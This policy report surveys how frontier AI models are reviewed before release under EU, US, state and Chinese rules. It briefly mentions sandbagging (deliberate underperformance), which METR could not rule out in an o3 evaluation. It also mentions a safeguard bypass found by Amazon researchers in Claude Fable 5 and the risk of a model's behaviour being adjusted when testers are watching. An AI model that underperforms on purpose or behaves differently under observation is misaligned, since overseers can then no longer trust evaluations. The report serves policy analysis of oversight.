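Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote into its Framework. These are usually tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around the safeguards. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or limiting who can use the model, and repeated the assessment.

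This amounts to a decision rule, but the company applies it to itself. A company with lenient tiers could release a model that a stricter competitor would hold back. Having to justify those tiers in a document that the AI Office receives may discourage the most obvious abuses.

The company records the whole process in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report has to include, among other things:

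- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company elicited the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out
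- any available reports from outside evaluators

The random samples are a sensible requirement because a summary score can hide a badly designed test. If a model was marked as failing a hacking task because the testing software crashed, an official who reads the transcripts might notice.

Finally, the company gives the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it releases the model, so the Office may receive hundreds of pages on the same day that customers get the model. The company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report.

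The interim report must contain the company's reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. It doesn't have to include the evaluation results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports. A signatory could therefore publish a model's weights and send the test results three weeks later. The company must complete the full assessment before release, but the AI Office may not see most of the evidence until afterwards.

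The Code also requires updates to the Model Report, and it lets companies reuse some evidence from similar models.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. An independent evaluator doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The evaluator also needs expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security. The company chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice in the Model Report.

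A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. For the search, the Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model.

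That exemption is understandable, since few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. But it also means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement instead of delaying releases. A company might therefore be content to offer low pay and a tight schedule and attract no evaluators.

After release, signatories have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This access may well produce better evidence than pre-launch tests because the evaluators have more time, but the evidence arrives after the model is already on the market.

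### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, the part that deals with testing before release. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, weren't on the list either.

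Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey Article 55. If they don't follow a harmonised European standard either, the article requires them to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information.

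The Act sets no date by which a non-signatory has to provide this demonstration, and it doesn't prescribe a Model Report. Such a company has to carry out its evaluations and keep the results on file, but it may not have to send them to anyone until the Commission asks. Under the five grades of release condition, signatories face something close to a submission rule, while non-signatories face something closer to a testing rule. A company that wants to keep its test results private for as long as possible might therefore be better off not signing. But it would give up a known way of showing compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

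### A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans a new model in January 2027. Training will take 100 days at a steady 4 × 10^23 operations a day, for a total of 4 × 10^25. The model will cross the 10^25 threshold after 25 days, but the company can't wait until then, because it already knows from its plan that the model will cross it. The calendar below ignores public holidays.

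| Date in 2027 | What the company does | Source of the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | Settles on a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations | Starts the two-week notification period |
| By 18 January | Notifies the Commission | Article 52 |
| 1 February to 12 May | Trains the model, with quick tests at points set in advance | Code |
| By 15 February | Confirms its Framework | Code: four weeks after notification |
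| By 22 February | Gives the AI Office the Framework | Code: five business days after confirmation |
| 12 April to 10 May | Advertises for outside evaluators | Code: one way to show an early search |
| 17 May to 14 June | Runs the full evaluations, with inside and outside teams | Article 55; the Code suggests at least 20 business days |
| 14 June to 9 July | Decides whether the risks are acceptable, adds safeguards and tests again | Article 55 and Code |
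| 12 July | Releases the model, with its documentation complete, its training-data summary published and a full or interim Model Report sent | Article 53 and Code |
| By 2 August | Sends the full Model Report, if it used the delay | Code: 15 business days after release |

The company chooses its own dates for training, testing and release. If it had finished testing sooner, it could have released the model sooner.

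Suppose the June tests show that the model can break into a well-defended company network with little human help, and that the company's Framework treats this as unacceptable without strong safeguards. The company adds a filter that blocks hacking requests, has testers try to get past it, and concludes on 9 July that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone at the AI Office might think the filter is too weak, but the Code doesn't require the company to tell the Office about the June results until 12 July, or 2 August if it uses the delay.

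The company notifies the AI Office of the model on 18 January, 25 weeks before releasing it on 12 July, so the Office has plenty of time to ask questions. But the documents it receives without asking in that period describe the company's procedures and contain very little about this particular model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent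 experts supports the office. The Commission has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies to complain about a model they build on, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30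 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

The questions about external evaluations are the most relevant to a release condition. A company can use the Code's exemption if it couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but outsiders have little way of knowing how hard it looked. If the company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92, according to Mondaq.

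*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December 2026, the Commission's publicly known enforcement against model developers consisted of questions like these. It had announced no fine, withdrawal or evaluation of its own.

On 12 March 2026, the Commission published a draft implementing regulation that would set the rules for those evaluations. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft also lists model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access available to the developer's own employees. It would also let the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that could track the tests, because a company could otherwise watch what the officials were testing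 and adjust the model's behaviour.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed these provisions but argued that the access terms were still too weak. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asks the Commission to state that it can test versions both with and without safeguards. As an example of what happens when access is limited, Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR reported that its setup couldn't rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by the model.

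The gap may be smaller than Uuk suggests. A developer's employees can usually work with a version that has few safeguards, so the draft's clause on employee-level access might already cover access to that version. Someone with the weights can also often train the model to stop refusing requests. But a developer could dispute either point, and a clear sentence in the regulation would save months of argument. The Code is more explicit that evaluators hired by companies should have the least-restricted version where appropriate, and it would be strange for the Commission's own experts to have less access.

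Uuk also objects that the draft sets no minimum duration for an evaluation and doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission would consider ties to industry over the previous 12 months, whereas the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for drug companies in the past three years. Even so, Uuk recommends a transition period until August 2028 in which experts could come straight from AI companies, because so few qualified people work elsewhere.

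A shortage of staff could limit the Commission at least as much as the access rules do. When the Code came out, the chairs of its drafting group backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They contrasted the Commission's slow hiring with the UK AI Security Institute's success in recruiting leading specialists at salaries that were unusually high for government. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

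### Could the Commission stop a launch?

Some people read the Act as giving the Commission control over market access. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Much in the legal texts supports this.

Because of the notification duty, the Commission learns of a model months before launch. Article 93 lets the Commission request restrictions on a model without evaluating it first. A recital reproduced in Springlex (2024) also lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce developers' duties. The draft implementing regulation would go further by allowing interim measures, which are temporary orders during an investigation, such as preventing a model from being made available on the market. Uuk asks the Commission to clarify that these measures also cover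 models already on sale, which suggests he thinks they more clearly cover unreleased ones.

A developer could dispute the Commission's power to act before a model is released. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the developer might argue that an unreleased model is outside the Commission's authority. It could also argue that an implementing regulation may only fill in the Act's details, not create a new power to block launches. The Commission could answer that Article 52 plainly applies during training and that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. The Commission's argument seems stronger, since waiting for the launch would defeat the purpose of requiring an early notification. But the EU's courts would have to decide, and a case could easily last longer than the model's time on the market.

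The Omnibus gives the AI Office firmer powers over AI systems, including the chatbots that developers build on their own models. It can prohibit or restrict a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. According to Uuk, neither the Act nor the draft sets out how daily penalties would work for models. The powers over systems enforce the rules on systems, such as the ban on certain uses and the duty to label AI-generated content. They don't obviously allow the AI Office to take a chatbot offline because the developer tested the underlying model badly.

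Even if the Commission can stop a launch, a developer doesn't need its permission to go ahead. This makes the Act similar to Anthropic's proposal for a US power to block dangerous models, and less strict than drug approval. The difference from drug approval may be smaller in practice. Few companies would launch a model over the AI Office's objection if they could be fined 3% of turnover, so an informal warning could work almost as well as a refusal.

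But the AI Office would have to know enough to object. In the example above, officials who wanted to stop the July launch would have to ask for the test results in June, because the Code doesn't require the company to send them before launch day.

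## Government reviews before release in the United States and China

US officials can sometimes test a model weeks before its release, earlier than the AI Office would receive the developer's results under the EU's Code of Practice. But no federal law requires developers to allow this testing. They rely on agreements with individual companies and, since August 2026, on a voluntary framework that the White House decided not to publish. China requires companies to test a chatbot, reach set pass rates and file the results with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public, although the tests mostly concern what the chatbot says about politics and other sensitive subjects.

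### CAISI's testing agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their frontier models before release. These were the federal government's first such agreements. Within a few months, the institute and its British counterpart had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. They measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, tried to get around its safeguards, and published a joint report.

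On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements on pre-deployment evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Under these agreements government experts run their own tests, as they would under an examination rule, but a company can decline to sign and CAISI has no power to delay a release.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. In April the center's director lost the job within days of being hired, and his successor resigned after a few months.

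By November the administration had renamed CAISI again, calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and money. Outsiders will have trouble telling who is right without published reports.

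### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text in the Federal Register gives the main role to security agencies instead of CAISI. Section 3 required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up, within 60 days, a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body.

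Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using the benchmark. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else. The order says early access should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, presumably by giving power companies and banks time to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

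The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order covers fewer dangers than most proposals for pre-deployment evaluation. A model that could help design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't count as a covered model under the order.

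Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, though people often describe it as a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. It also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that objected to its treatment would have to rely on another law.

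### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those other powers and sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, so the directive could apply to people working in California.

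Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Those safeguards were supposed to limit the model's use for tasks such as finding security flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

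According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days and the shutdown 19, which is why accounts of the length differ. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

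The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This restricted stage lasted two weeks. De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had approved access in early August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She also points out that the rollout left basic questions about the 30-day review unanswered, such as when it starts, what would justify extending it, and what happens when it ends.

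The GPT-5.6 rollout is closer than the Fable 5 case to what the order describes, because the government acted before general release and OpenAI appears to have agreed to a request. With Fable 5, the government withdrew a product that customers were already using. In both cases, officials acted before the agencies had finished the framework.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the text with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would share the details only with companies taking part.

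What the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they describe these provisions:

- A covered model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and says that it doesn't restrict them after release.
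- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will get but leaves less time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch.

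Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds, since nobody can practically recall published weights. On 5 August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, so it may have seen the problem.

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final copy contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. Officials had not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so the companies were working largely from memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirms that the White House still hadn't published the text on 10 September.

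### The case for secrecy

The administration has said little in public about its reasons. A White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal reports two other defences, that publication could harm national security and that the framework will keep changing as the technology develops.

There is a strong security argument for keeping the benchmark secret. If the test tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would no longer be a good measure of general hacking ability. Publishing the tasks might also reveal attack methods that only intelligence agencies know, or show foreign governments which capabilities American officials worry about most.

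The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the review procedure than for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent, because for decades the government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect, since an encryption key's length is visible in the product's design, while somebody has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. Even so, publishing the length of a review, its possible outcomes or the route for an appeal would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer.

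Secrecy also makes the review less useful to the government. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies that officials haven't briefed may decide not to submit their models because they know too little about the process. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a further complaint from smaller developers, that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A large company that has seen the rules can plan its launch around them, but a start-up may not learn that its model is covered until the model is nearly finished.

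### Whether the voluntary review works as an approval

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Mondaq's legal commentary *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that the order does not make approval mandatory but appears intended to achieve a similar result through voluntary participation.

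The Fable 5 episode gives even reluctant developers a reason to take part. Suppose a company expects a review to delay its launch by 30 days, and expects a sudden government shutdown to do as much damage as a 300-day delay because some customers would leave for good. The review is worth the wait if it reduces the chance of a shutdown by more than 10 percentage points (30 ÷ 300). The company can't estimate that chance well because the government hasn't said what would lead it to act, so a cautious company would probably agree to the review.

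This still differs from approval, because a developer can ignore the framework and release its model, and the government then needs another legal power to stop it. Export controls worked against Fable 5 partly because Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. A company with verified American customers might have been able to keep serving them.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Thierer's criticism. The US government can block some models, which developers have good reason to fear, and has published almost nothing about how it will use that power. The European Commission can also seek a model's withdrawal, but that power is set out in a published article and backed by fines. Cato Institute (2026) objects that the framework hides the criteria, the trusted partners and the reasoning behind each decision. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether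 a review has ever led a company to delay or abandon a model.

The secrecy also keeps the American review from doing much of what a release condition is supposed to do. Under REACH, a company can look up which studies it has to supply and start them early, but a US developer can't prepare for a classified benchmark with a classified threshold. The order doesn't require the developer to produce any test evidence of its own, and officials haven't said publicly which results would satisfy them.

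### The September accord and its aftermath

On 29 September, leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a one-page document that creates no enforceable federal requirements. The companies agreed to keep internal controls and a safety team, to have outsiders audit or evaluate their work, and to make a board committee responsible for checking that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding.

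The accord doesn't make release depend on any of this. The independent evaluation it promises could produce more evidence about new models, but a company that broke that promise would face no penalty under the accord. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing the administration had released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI risks and standards for advanced models. Its charter also proposes that it consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government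 about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would give officials more information about incidents but wouldn't make companies test models before release.

As of early December 2026, federal review of frontier models before release remained voluntary in the United States. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, but the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, may see it differently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections.

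### State laws

The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, among other things. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can remove details from the report to protect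 trade secrets, public safety or national security.

These large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must comply with it. This could sometimes prevent a release. For example, if a company's framework says that it will not deploy a model with dangerous biological capabilities until it has installed certain safeguards, deploying the model without them would violate state law. SB 53 does not, however, require the company to make that commitment in the first place.

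The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could relax a rule, release the model, and explain the change several weeks later. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

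New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have assessed the risk first, but the state could have challenged that assessment in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the prohibition.

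The final text follows California's closely, including the report at release. New York gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, while California normally allows 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement about their company and its ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That filing covers the company, unlike REACH's registration of each substance.

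Both states have publication rules. According to Lau and colleagues, a Democratic bill in Congress would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill, so equally strict or stricter state duties might survive.

### China's tests and filings

China has required security assessments for many generative AI services since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithms. Regulators have interpreted this condition broadly enough to cover general chatbots. The measures don't apply to research or internal use if no service is offered to the Chinese public.

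*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, sets out the details of the assessment. A national standard replaced it in November 2025 and takes broadly the same approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringements of individual rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the country's image, but also promoting terrorism and violence.

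The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also prepares at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another 500 it should answer. It then draws samples from these banks and checks the model's responses against the following minimum standards.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
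| Content, checked against forbidden keywords | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Content, checked by a classification model | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Suppose human reviewers judge 920 of a model's 1,000 answers acceptable, and the model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse. It passes both tests, with scores of 92% and 96%. If it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 8%, it fails the last test. That test prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse almost everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model can't pass by refusing all political questions.

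The provider must also examine its training data. Reviewers check a random sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider can run the whole assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

The company then submits the results, along with material such as its list of blocked keywords and test questions, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the file to the national regulator for a final review. A company that builds its product on a model that another company has already filed can usually follow a simpler registration process.

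China officially calls the procedure "filing", but it works much like an approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were running their own tests on models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Developers can read the pass rates in advance but still have to guess what the officials want. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company consulted its peers, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

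The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the process hasn't kept companies from launching many chatbots. A government can therefore require test evidence before release and apply the rule to hundreds of AI products. The rule is stricter in one respect than registration under REACH, which has no pass mark. But REACH specifies standard laboratory methods, while Chinese providers write their own test questions, so a 93% score from one company may not be equivalent to 93% from another.

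The pass rates would also be far too low for a test of catastrophic risk. A regulator might accept a chatbot that gives an unsuitable answer to 1 in 10 sensitive questions, particularly if filters catch some of those answers later. The same failure rate would be alarming for requests to help make a biological weapon, because one useful answer could be enough. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people or help create malware and biological weapons, but it sets no questions or pass rates for these dangers.

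## Proposals for a binding rule: who decides, and what happens if the evaluator is late

Several proposals would replace the voluntary federal review in the United States with a binding rule. Most would require someone other than the developer to examine the most capable models. They differ on whether anyone should be able to stop a release and on what should happen if the evaluator doesn't finish in time.

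Three of the proposals come from leading AI companies or the people who run them. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) followed eight days later. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a national standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

The other three are bills in Congress, each with sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In the U.S. Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsor the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

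| Proposal | Models covered | Evaluator | Standard | Power to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable, with the threshold left open | CAISI | No pass mark | None |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 operations, if the developer also meets a revenue or spending test | An independent evaluator that the developer engages | No significant risk of catastrophe after safeguards, and an adequate evaluation | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
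| Hassabis's standards body | Those that reach set benchmark scores | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body's assessment protocol | None at first, later the body |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers only | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | The NSA | The developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA, in effect |
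| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Above 10^26 operations | The Department of Energy | The developer takes part in the testing programme | A ban on deployment by developers that don't take part |

### Testing each model before release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test each covered model and recommend fixes, but the developer would decide whether to release it. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who annotated OpenAI's text provision by provision, compares this to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a duty of disclosure. Khan thinks the arrangement could work for most risks. It is weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

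A lawsuit might also fail. OpenAI says developers should not get blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but it doesn't say how careful a developer would have to be, or whether following the rules would count as a defence. Khan also warns that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, so a neutral statute could rest on benchmarks that the industry had largely shaped.

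Hassabis models his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding, which would help pay for expert staff and computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily share models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or had openly available weights.

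That later stage would require approval before release, but Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory, how long the body could take to evaluate each model, or how a company could appeal. Stockbrokers can appeal FINRA's disciplinary decisions to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court, and Congress could create a similar route for AI companies.

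The American AI Security Act would start with mandatory reviews. Before a covered model's first release, and again after substantial modifications, its developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. According to MeriTalk, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so they would have far more force than CAISI's would under OpenAI's plan. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

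The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over information on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. However, a developer that took part and got bad results could still release its model without breaking the ban. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and that system could be stricter.

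### Reviewing the developer

Anthropic's framework has no fixed review period before each launch. A developer would publish a system card with each materially more capable model and a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would regularly examine the company's models and publish a review of its latest risk report. A government agency would then look for any of four violations:

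- a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation is missing
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards

If the agency found a violation, it could fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem. It could restrict models already in use only in extreme cases. A company that released a model without the required evaluation could therefore keep selling it while the agency blocked its next one. The prospect of that delay might still deter most companies, since a frontier developer that can't release new models quickly loses customers to competitors.

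Anthropic lists several optional limits on the agency's power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for each remedy instead of imposing it directly, with a faster procedure or temporary measures if a catastrophe seemed imminent. Developers could challenge remedies through expedited court review. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so that it could respond only to the listed violations.

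This last limit could cause trouble if the evaluator concludes that a model is safe but government scientists with classified information disagree. The agency would have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, even if neither was the real problem. The draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in the autumn seems to avoid this, because the government would make its own finding of an imminent risk.

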